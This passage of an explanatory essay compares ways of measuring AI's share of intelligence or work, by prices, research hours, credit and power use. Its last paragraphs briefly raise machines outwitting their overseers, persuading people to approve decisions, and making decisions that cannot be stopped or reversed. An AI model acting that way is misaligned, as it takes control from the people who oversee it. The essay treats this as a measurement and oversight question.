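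Prices also depend on scarcity. Brock gives the example of a translator whose rates fall because of machine translation, although she translates as well as before. In the invented economy, suppose people used to charge $50 for each of the 99 tasks that machines now do for 10 cents. At the old prices, the machines' work is worth $4,950 and the human share is 2 per cent, compared with 91 per cent at today's prices. Neither year's prices, nor any other year's, give the one correct share. Statisticians who measure economic growth have the same difficulty with computers, which have become both much better and much cheaper, and they regularly update the prices they use.

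Measured by price, the human share can rise because machines improve. If better technology cuts the price of a machine's task from 10 cents to 1 cent and nothing else changes, the human share rises from 91 to 99 per cent. Musk expects goods and services to become "close to free", according to The Spectator. Unless people buy far more of what machines produce, that would make the machines' share by price very small, even though he expects their share of intelligence to exceed 99 per cent.

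The defence therefore works if people who use the number call it a share of spending, or of the value of mental work, and state which prices it is based on. If they call it a share of intelligence, readers may draw conclusions about ability that prices don't support.

### Which shares are useful

AI's share of research effort is probably the most useful version, because AI that does much of the work of AI research could speed up its own development. Each week, the invented laboratory does research that would take people 16,000 hours. Even if its machines became infinitely fast, the staff would still need 4,000 hours for their part, so the laboratory could work at most four times as fast as they could without AI. If people had to do only 1 per cent of the work, the limit would be 100 times. A forecaster can calculate these limits without measuring intelligence.

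Calculating the human share from hours of work assumes that the mix of work stays the same and that the hours are accurate, but their accuracy is doubtful for discoveries that no person has made. The share also leaves out whether the results were any good and who chose the research question, even though an hour spent choosing the right experiment may matter more than a hundred spent running the wrong one.

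The human share also cannot show who deserves the credit. Suppose a laboratory would finish only 40 per cent of its projects without AI, and only 10 per cent without people. AI then accounts for 60 per cent of the results and people for 90 per cent, which adds up to 150 per cent. The total exceeds 100 per cent because at least half of the projects needed both and are counted twice, whereas a share has to divide the credit for them.

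Other shares answer narrower questions. Electricity companies need to know AI's share of power use, but that share doesn't measure what the power achieves. Governments that tax wages need to know how much people earn compared with what customers pay for AI. That comparison leaves out unpaid work, such as raising children, and the payments for AI go to the machines' owners, who are also people. A manager may want to know what fraction of tasks machines complete, but that figure depends on how finely the work is divided. If a person writes a report and a machine then corrects its 50 paragraphs, the human share is about 2 per cent when each correction counts as a separate task and 50 per cent when they all count as one.

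None of these shares would show who is in control, which is what most worries Musk about total machine intelligence reaching a million times the human total. He compares people with chimpanzees, who can't give us orders. A chimpanzee's brain weighs roughly 30 per cent as much as a person's, so a zookeeper in charge of 30 chimpanzees has only about a tenth of the brain tissue in the building, but she is in control because she can plan, call for help and lock the doors.

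A few machines that could outwit their overseers might be dangerous even if people held 99 per cent of total intelligence by some measure. A regulator worried about control would learn more from the share of important decisions, such as large payments or changes to a power grid, that machines make and no one can stop or reverse. Measuring that share requires a list of important decisions, and people would disagree about the list. It also leaves out decisions that people approve because machines persuaded them to. But inspectors could at least count the decisions, and anyone could check whether the number was rising.
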